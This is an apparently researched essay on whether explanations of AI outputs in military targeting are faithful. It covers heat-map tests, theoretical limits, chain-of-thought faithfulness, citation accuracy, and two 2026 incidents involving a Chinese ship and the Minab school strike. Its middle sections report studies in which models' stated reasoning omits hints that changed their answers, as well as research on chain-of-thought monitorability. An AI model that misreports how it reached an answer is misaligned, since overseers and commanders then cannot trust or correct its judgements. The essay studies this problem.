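The analyst learns that the trees account for 44 per cent of the score, but not that the trees add little by themselves. Of the 4 points, 2.5 arise only when both parts are visible, and both methods split these equally between the two parts. The shares also depend on what the software puts in place of a hidden part. Grey paint, a blur and a patch of grass could each give different shares.

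### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a minimal change to the input that would have changed the output. Rudin gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. For the vehicle, software would alter the photograph in small steps until the label changed to "truck", keeping the total change as small as possible. The explanation might be "with a tube two metres shorter, this would be a truck".

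The analyst then knows what to check, for example whether a shadow makes the tube look longer than it is. This does not show that only the tube mattered, since removing the trees might also have changed the label. If the software is allowed to alter any pixel, it may find a change too slight for a person to see, leaving the analyst nothing to check.

Rudin mainly objects that counterfactuals do not help people combine the model's output with information from elsewhere. If a patrol reports that fuel convoys use the road beside the trees, the analyst still does not know how much that report should lower the launcher score.

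### Heat maps from scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all. They made maps for several photographs using a network that recognises everyday objects. Then they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back through the layers. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely.

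| Method | Effect of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient (sensitivity of the score to each pixel) | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed |
| Integrated gradients | Bird stayed recognisable, but positive and negative values became mixed up |
| Gradient multiplied by the image | Same as integrated gradients |
| Guided backpropagation (a gradient that discards negative values on its way back through the network) | No visible change |
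| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) | No visible change |

In a second test, the team trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels but did no better than guessing on new images. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained model and marks sharp transitions in an image. The team analysed a one-layer network and found that the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units differs between edges and uniform areas, so edges stand out whatever the network has learned. Multiplying a gradient by the image has a similar effect, because the image's own shapes remain visible in the result.

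Guided backpropagation could therefore outline the launcher neatly even if the network had learned nothing about launchers. An analyst who saw the outline might take it as support for the label.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight-scrambling test depends on the images used. It tested constructed images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The 2018 failures may therefore be partly due to the use of photographs in which one object dominates. The relevant tests for Maven would use detectors and aerial images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted both tests to detectors.

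### Removing what the map highlights

A map that changes when the weights change may still be wrong about what the network uses. To check this, testers hide parts of the image and see how the output changes. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a version with two runs, one removing the most highlighted regions first and the other the least highlighted. If the map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second.

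According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the outcome depends on the size of the hidden regions, what replaces them, and whether testers follow the score of the predicted label or the true one. The network may also never have seen a grey square over the tube in training, so the score could fall because of the square rather than because the tube is hidden. In a study that the paper cites, Hooker and others dealt with this by retraining the networks on images without the highlighted parts. Several explanation methods then did about as well as a random ranking of the pixels.

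Testers can also fill the gap with realistic scenery from an image generator, but this doesn't suit every task. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studied networks that recognise AI-generated pictures, where generated scenery would add the traces the network looks for. It reports a negative result for heat maps on that task, but notes that several methods beat a random baseline on ordinary object recognition.

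A sharper map can be less faithful to how the model reached its output. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM, whose maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings, with Grad-CAM++, a variant whose maps fitted tightly around the fingers. When the network was given only the region that Grad-CAM++ had highlighted, its confidence fell by 97.4 per cent on average. It had been using the rest of the hand, which the tighter maps left out.

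That result is a reason for caution with military imagery, where developers also want neater maps. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) proposes a new method for radar targets because Grad-CAM's maps can miss parts of the target and lose detail. A map that closely follows a launcher's outline is easier to read, but if the network also used the ground around the launcher, the map does not show that.

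Grad-CAM has done better than guided backpropagation in these tests. But its results on hands and household objects do not establish that it is faithful for a particular launcher detector, so an armed force would have to run the tests on its own network and images. This requires access to the network. With that access, gradient-based heat maps are quick to produce, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes.

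### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Two recent papers try to prove limits that no future method could overcome. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates it. The complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The central theorem holds that

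if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

where c is a constant. The proof is short. If g gave the same output as f for every input, the program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

The theorem does not show how often the two disagree. A one-page rule that matched a launcher detector on all but one of a billion photographs would be consistent with it. Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This holds if "error" means the worst error on any input, since a single wrong label then makes the error more than negligible, but the average error could still be tiny.

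Rao also argues that an explanation can be much shorter if it only has to hold for inputs close to one case. Rao assumes that the score cannot change faster than L times the change in the input, so the score stays within δ of its original value for any image within a distance of δ/L from the photograph. If L is 2 and δ is 0.05, the statement "the launcher score is about 0.95" is accurate to within 0.05 for every image within a distance of 0.025, but it gives no reason for the score. For wider neighbourhoods, the proof appears incomplete because it divides the area into small regions without accounting for the information needed to give each region its value.

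Accurate local explanations are therefore mathematically possible, but an explanation can be accurate in Rao's sense without being informative. It can also imitate the model's outputs using a different method from the model's, as the rule based on race does.

### The length of a completely faithful explanation

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is short enough for people to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. Their proof allows for models whose outputs are partly random.

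For an input x, an output y and an explanation of ℓ bits, the inequality is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Q(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the output, so the first term is small when the model performs well. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input, and c is a constant. The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation reveals all the probabilities, and anyone who knows them can specify the output with about −log₂ Q(y | x) more bits. Together, the explanation and those bits amount to a program for the output, so they must be at least as long as the shortest such program.

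Suppose the shortest program for a correct target report is 10,000 bits long, and the model gives that report a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. If c is negligible, the explanation must be at least about 7,970 bits long. That is about 1,140 characters of plain text, which an officer could read in about a minute.

As this example shows, the theorem may require little in practice. A program can always contain the output, so C(y | x) cannot be much larger than the output. Apart from the constant, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the text it explains, and it requires almost nothing for a label from a list of three. Real explanations may have to be far longer than this minimum. The only completely faithful account that developers certainly have is the model itself. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits at eight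 bits per parameter. At the reading speed they use, 238 words a minute, a person would need about 14 years without a break to read it.

The theorem does not rule out partial explanations or faithful answers to narrow questions, such as whether the label would change if the trees were absent. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the behaviour that matters for the application, but they leave open how faithful a partial explanation can be.

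### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand without a separate explanation. If an explanation were completely faithful, she argues, it would equal the original model and nobody would need the original. If it matches the model only 90 per cent of the time, users cannot tell whether it matches in the case in front of them.

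She also rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. On data from one Florida county, these rules predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
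4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A shorter list of inputs also reduces the chance of a mistake. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries at random, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Rudin thinks accurate, readable models may often exist because limited data usually allow many different models to perform almost equally well, and at least one of these may be simple.

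Her evidence is strongest for records with meaningful entries, such as ages and prior offences. The scoring systems that armed forces use to rank people work on comparable data. If a readable score gave two points for sharing a phone with a known militant, an officer who knew that the phone belonged to a cousin could discount those points. A readable score can still be wrong. It might count every policeman as a militant, for example, but someone could see that rule and object to it.

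One objection is that no readable model performs as well on images or free text. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in computer vision and that a short list of pixels would make no sense as an explanation. She instead proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with prototypes, which are parts of its training images. To identify a sparrow, it compares the head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes another image classifier with built-in explanations, whose heat maps changed greatly when the researchers scrambled its weights.

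The reply is therefore too sweeping for images, but a prototype network is only partly readable. It could show an analyst that the tube resembles a launch tube in a training photograph, and the sum that leads to "launcher" would be the network's real calculation. However, the layers that compute this resemblance are still a neural network, and a good decoy would resemble the same prototype.

The reply is much stronger for free text. Rudin offers no readable model that can summarise drone reports or draft a target file, and Suzuki and Wang observe that computers could not generate text well enough until large language models arrived. An armed force could have a language model extract facts from reports and feed them into a readable scoring rule. People could inspect the rule but would still have to check the extracted facts against the reports.

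Rudin proposes that regulators ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs as well. Her weaker proposal would make organisations report how accurate a readable alternative is. For targeting, the weaker rule would at least show how much accuracy a commander gains by using an opaque model.

### What the inside of a language model reveals

Internal analysis of a language model starts from its hidden states rather than its chain of thought, which is text that the model generates like any other output. The simplest tool, a probe, can detect some answers that are doubtful but worded as certain.

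A probe detects information in the hidden states, but the model may not have used it. Suppose a language model that also processes images identifies a vehicle in a photograph as a launcher, and a probe detects from the hidden states that the photograph also contains trees. The trees may have had no effect on the answer. To find out, researchers would have to change the part of the hidden states that carries the information about trees and see whether the model still answers "launcher". Liu and Chu ran a test of this kind when they forced the hidden states of two equivalent prompts to match.

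With such experiments, researchers can answer only one question at a time, and they have to think of the question first. They won't train a probe to look for the trees unless they already suspect that the trees matter. Suzuki and Wang add that their theorem also covers a model's internal workings, because one can treat the hidden states as part of the output.

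## Whether a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Heat maps and probes require access to the network and someone who can interpret the results, but an officer can simply ask a language model why it identified a building as a command post. It might reply, "Eleven vehicles visited the site between midnight and 04:00, which is typical of a headquarters." A staff officer would justify a judgement in much the same way, so the reply looks like the explanation a commander wants.

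Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using written reasoning in their models or data also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

However, the explanation is further output from the same model, and its reasons need not match whatever led to the answer. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares this with a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people explained why they preferred one item to another by giving plausible reasons that did not reflect how they had decided. Someone therefore has to test whether a model's reasons are faithful, meaning that they report what produced the answer.

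### Reasons before and after the answer

Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. A model can also write a justification afterwards, usually because the user or the prompt template asks for one.

Each token a model generates depends only on the text before it, so a justification written after an answer cannot have influenced that answer. Suppose a model gives "warehouse" a probability of 60 per cent and "command post" 30 per cent, and the random draw picks "command post". If the analyst then asks why, the model will probably list signs of a command post, although the label came from the draw.

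A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model processes it first. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested three models on questions about affordable housing. Between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices changed when the models were asked to give reasons before answering. An analyst who adds "explain your reasoning first" to a prompt may therefore get a different identification. But the study does not show that the models chose for the reasons they wrote.

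Sometimes the answer is largely settled before the reasoning begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes to read a model's final answer from its internal state before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed that state towards a different answer, the model changed its answer. Its reasoning then sometimes contained false premises, or a conclusion that did not follow from the premises.

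*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. A model may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words do not describe that computation. It may also encode information in its choice or order of words, which a reader would not notice.

### Experiments with hints

Researchers usually do not know what led a model to its answer, so they test its stated reasoning by adding a hint to the question. They select the cases in which the hint changed the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

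In 2023, Turpin and others published an early test of whether a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes how they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The feature affected the models' answers, but the stated reasoning did not mention it.

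In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers added six types of hint to exam questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation did not show that it was complete.

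Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options and rarely worked. The other five led models to switch to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
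|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Results ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

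The rates also depend on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 75 per cent of Young's cases, almost twice Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed. Classifying the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 per cent. Each model answered each version only once, so some of the switches may have been due to chance. These percentages cannot be used to estimate the rate for a targeting system, but both studies found many cases in which the reasoning left out something that had probably changed the answer.

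The final answer usually reveals even less than the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87 per cent of the chains of thought but only 29 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If a target file contains only the final answer and its short justification, the commander would probably not see any mention of the hint. Even the armed force may not have the full chain of thought, because developers can be reluctant to share text that competitors could use to train their own models.

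*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can leave out a hint that influenced the answer and still be faithful, because the steps it does include may also have contributed. This is a fair objection to calling every such chain a false account. But the omission is still a problem in a target file, because an officer cannot discount an influence without knowing about it.

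### When a task requires written reasoning

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the hints in these experiments were too easy to use. A model can take an answer from a metadata tag without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the tag to appear in its written reasoning.

METR therefore gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, each with one of 131 clues. Some clues were simple, while others took several steps to work out. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. If a model then solved the problem, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR also measured whether each model could work out the clue without writing out its reasoning.

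The results included 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without a chain of thought. A model plausibly failed both to show the main steps and to mention the clue in only three of these runs. Doing either was enough to pass, whereas Anthropic's stricter standard required the model to acknowledge the clue. The models did not reliably meet that standard, even on complex clues.

A second language model, given the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that had not. If only one answer in 100 relied on an improper clue, about 79 per cent of the flags would be false alarms, just as most alerts are false when targets are rare. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models follow the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

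Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why difficult tasks leave more evidence in a model's chain of thought. While a standard language model computes a token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A later layer's result can reach an earlier layer only through a token the model has written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought at some point, although people may not be able to understand what the model wrote there.

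A model needs many steps that build on each other to work out whether three aircraft can refuel, reach a site and leave before dawn, so a planner has some reason to expect its written reasoning to include the main ones. The model may need hardly any steps to label a building. If so, its written reasoning is least informative about how it decided what the building is, the judgement a strike most depends on.

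According to TNW (2026), about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations signed the 2025 paper. They warned that chains of thought were a fragile source of evidence, which developers could weaken by rewarding reasoning that looks good or by designing models that do more of their reasoning internally. They asked developers to test how well chains of thought reveal misbehaviour, publish the results and take them into account before releasing a model.

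In 2026, the three developers reported that their models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged this of GPT-6 Astra compared with its predecessor. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible. These reports mainly concern attempts to catch deliberate misbehaviour, whereas an officer checking a target file is usually looking for ordinary mistakes. But OpenAI also reported that Astra could do many more tasks without any written reasoning, so METR's reassuring result would apply to fewer tasks.

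### Testing whether a label changed the answer

Suppose an officer has a hunch about a two-storey building and asks for a drone flight over it. The report mentions eleven vehicles that visited overnight, and it arrives in a file named "suspected_command_post_07". The software includes the file name in the prompt. The model identifies the building as a command post and gives the vehicles as its reason.

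The analyst could ask whether the file name mattered, but the model would generate that reply in the same way as the first explanation. A better test is to change the label, keep everything else the same and compare the answers. Testers can also keep the label and remove the vehicles. They should run each version many times, because a model's explanation can vary between runs as well as its answer, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. The results might look like this:

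| File name | Vehicles in the report | "Command post" in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| suspected_command_post_07 | Yes | 46 |
| site_07 | Yes | 14 |
| suspected_command_post_07 | No | 43 |
| site_07 | No | 9 |

Changing the file name eliminates 32 of the 46 "command post" answers. Removing the vehicles instead eliminates only three, which could easily be chance. The file name, which the model did not mention, therefore affects the identification much more than the vehicles, which it gave as its reason.

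A label can be legitimate evidence, for example if an analyst chose it after reading an intercepted message. Here the label was only the officer's hunch. The model's output presents that hunch as a finding, and a commander might count the two as separate opinions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a similar mismatch in GPT-5.2. The model had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men, which contradicted that principle. They generated only one answer per version, so chance may have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

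Explanations were still useful overall. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Five other models saw the tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

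The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed, so a rise in accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent would be a gain of 30 per cent. The gains for 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, so they probably contained some information about the model that an outsider lacked. However, in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictions made with the explanation were wrong.

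The changed-label test can find only influences that somebody thinks to vary, so if changing a label has no effect, another detail may still have influenced the answer. An armed force could routinely vary details that should not matter, such as file names, the order of reports and the name of the unit that requested the analysis. It could also remove file names from prompts.

### Citations to source documents

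A citation is easier to check than a reason because it refers to something outside the model. If a target file cites a drone report for the claim that eleven vehicles visited a site, an analyst can open the report and count the vehicles. But no document can confirm that the model answered "command post" because of them.

A model sometimes cites a source that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes this failure from citing a real source that does not support the claim. Software can catch an invented report by looking up its number in the database, but checking whether a real report supports the claim requires reading it.

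In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Link worked | Page was relevant | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
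| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

GPT-5.4's citations therefore nearly always led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half of the pages supported the claim they were cited for. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

The scoring may have been too strict in some cases because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the citation belonged only to the last one. Another language model judged whether the citations supported the sentences, though people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements. A database of short drone reports may also be easier to cite correctly than the web.

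Even an accurate citation may support only part of a claim. If a model cites the drone report for the claim that "the building is a command post", the report supports the observation of eleven vehicles but not the identification, because a bakery or a clinic could have as many visitors at night. A target file should cite sources for each observation and present the identification separately as an inference.

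A source can also support a claim without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It can answer from memory and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. They found that up to 57 per cent of citations were added afterwards in this way. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control they considered necessary and put the figure at about one in seven for questions based on Wikipedia. Training that rewarded models for correct answers did not reduce that share.

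This hardly matters for Berlin, since the document confirms the answer. It matters more if the file name led the model to "command post" and the model then cited three reports that fit. Testers can remove those reports and run the prompt again. If the answer stays the same, the reports may have contributed little to it, and the citations should not make the commander more confident in the model's judgement. The database might also contain a fourth report, which describes children arriving at the building each morning. An analyst who opened only the cited reports would miss it, so someone also has to search for evidence against the identification.

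## How a wrong output passes human review

False information got past human reviewers in two cases from 2026, although armed forces usually tell critics that human approval of every strike protects civilians from wrong outputs. In one case, officials caught the error while American troops were preparing to board a Chinese ship, and called off the operation. In the other, nobody caught the error in time, and a missile hit a school.

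### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN based its account on four anonymous sources.

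Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the officials who received it treated it as regular intelligence. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and found the mistake.

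Much of the information needed to explain the error is not public. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The ship's name, the exact date and the model are also unknown, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the manifest information, responded to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to AFP's story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). No official account appears to have followed.

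Retellings of CNN's report also differ on how the chatbot got the secret material. In The Indian Express's version, the analyst fed it in. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes a system that drew on intercepted signals stored in government databases. The cause of the error may therefore differ, because the analyst may have left out a document that explained the cargo in the first version, while a software search may have missed it in the second.

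Press coverage calls the error a hallucination. Business Today and TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* say that the chatbot invented details about the cargo, but most accounts report only that it misidentified the material, which could also mean it made a faulty inference. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which are used in both uranium enrichment plants and food factories. A model that labelled them "components of a nuclear weapons programme" would have mistaken a possible use for the actual one. An analyst checking for invented items would find the pumps on the manifest and might be reassured.

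### Where the uncertainty disappeared

If the pumps were the only evidence, a careful analyst would have written that they had many possible uses and that nothing connected the buyer with a weapons programme. The chatbot instead gave a wrong identification. It is not publicly known whether its answer expressed any doubt. According to TechRadar, it is also unclear whether the analyst knew of the mistake before the report circulated.

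The second use of AI could not correct the first, because putting a finding into a standard format adds no new evidence. The resulting text may have matched the finding perfectly and still have been wrong about the ship. Software that compares a summary with its source text would have passed it. Rewriting can also remove doubt expressed in the original, for example by shortening "may be components" to "components".

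The format also made the claim more credible. As Ynetnews points out, military decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as reliable. This was once fairly reasonable, because an analyst had to work through the material to write one. A language model can produce the same headings and tone in seconds without anyone checking the content.

The officers who then received the finished report apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so they had no special reason to compare the identification with the manifest. If several headquarters cited the report, a commander could also have mistaken one source for several, though it is unknown whether this happened.

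The delay caused by questioning the report also mattered more once aircraft were in the air. An analyst who spent an hour on the manifest earlier would only have delayed a document, but an hour's delay just before a boarding could let the ship leave the area.

The officials who found the error went back to the original data and noticed inconsistencies, according to Perfil. Why they looked again is not public. If the rules require such a check before every boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late, but if an officer just happened to ask where the report came from, the error was caught by chance. One source told CNN that similar hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, The Indian Express reports. The source did not say how many there were or how many of them reviewers caught, and errors that nobody catches are less likely to reach a journalist.

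### The school in Minab

During the same war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Business Today reports more than 150 civilians dead, including over 120 children, while Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports 175 to 180 dead. The building had once been part of a naval facility.

Public knowledge of the cause comes mainly from leaks. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, which did not show the school. A later Bloomberg report, summarised by Business Today, added that an analyst had recorded the site as a school years before the strike. The analyst entered this in a digital tool not linked to the main target database, so the warning did not reach the people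 who needed it. No full official report on the strike appears to be public.

Critics quickly blamed AI for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans instead. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle.news.

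Public evidence does not show that a model misidentified the building. Software may have ranked the site, or sped up planning and left less time to check it. But even a model working correctly would have labeled the site as military if the database listed it that way and the analyst's note was stored elsewhere.

Reviewers therefore need a different check to find stale data than to find hallucination. In the ship case, returning to the original data exposed the error. At Minab, the outdated record supported the choice of target, so a reviewer who opened it would have found that it matched the file. The reviewer would have needed to know when someone last confirmed the building's use, and to see newer evidence such as a recent photograph or the analyst's note.

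The usual remedies for hallucination don't help with an old record, because retrieval, citations and repeated questions would all lead back to the same entry. Linking the two databases might have prevented the strike, but only if somebody had read the resulting warning and removed the target.

Cooper's statement that humans approved the strike also doesn't specify what their review involved. An officer can approve a target after reading its file and finding nothing wrong, but verifying the target requires comparing the file with evidence from other sources. According to Air Force Times, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy was a central question in the inquiries and still had no official answer.

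Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades and that he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. If he is right, the people who should catch such errors were already scarce before AI increased the number of targets they could be asked to check.

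### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead an analyst to accept a box labelled "launcher" around a fuel truck, or to skip a corner of the image because the detector drew no box there. Some people have the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

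Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how these tendencies vary with people's knowledge of AI in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

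The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers, so the experiment cannot give an error rate for trained officers. It does suggest that a short introduction to AI could make some reviewers worse by giving them confidence before they understand how the software fails. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that several of CNN's sources had a related worry that young analysts in particular are used to chatbots and more likely to trust them without enough questioning. People who use a chatbot every day become familiar with it, but they miss most of its errors unless they check its answers.

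A natural remedy is to show reviewers why the software gave its answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each could in principle correct some of the other's mistakes. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

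The AI's advice improved results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so they did not help people tell wrong advice from right.

This effect could be harmful in targeting even if it raised overall accuracy. In a hypothetical example, reviewers examine 1,000 nominations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong.

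| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right nominations approved | 855 of 950 | 912 of 950 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Correct decisions overall | 89.5% | 94.2% |

Reviewers who see explanations make more correct decisions overall because they reject fewer good nominations, but they also approve twice as many wrong ones. A trial that reported only overall accuracy would favour the explanations, although a commander might consider ten extra strikes on wrong targets far worse than 57 extra delays.

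The results from 2021 predate chatbots that can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. Defense One (2026) describes a January study of such chatbots from the Wharton business school, which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results or applying their own judgement. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Defense One adds that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. This goes beyond ordinary automation bias, because these users had already recognised the error.

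A February paper from Princeton, also described by Defense One, found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence and reinforces what they already believe. An analyst who suspects that a ship is smuggling weapons parts and asks a chatbot to check the idea may come away more certain without having learned anything about the cargo. Neither study tested military reviewers, who have training and procedures that ordinary users lack but also work under deadlines.

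### How many errors a reviewer removes

The effect of review depends on how many errors there are and what share of them the reviewer catches. If e is the share of nominations that are wrong and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches, then

errors left = e × (1 − d)

If 5 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors reduces that to 1 per cent, while one who catches 20 per cent reduces it only to 4 per cent. Approval by either reviewer satisfies a rule that requires human approval.

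| Wrong before review | Errors caught | Wrong after review, per 1,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 5% | 20% | 40 |
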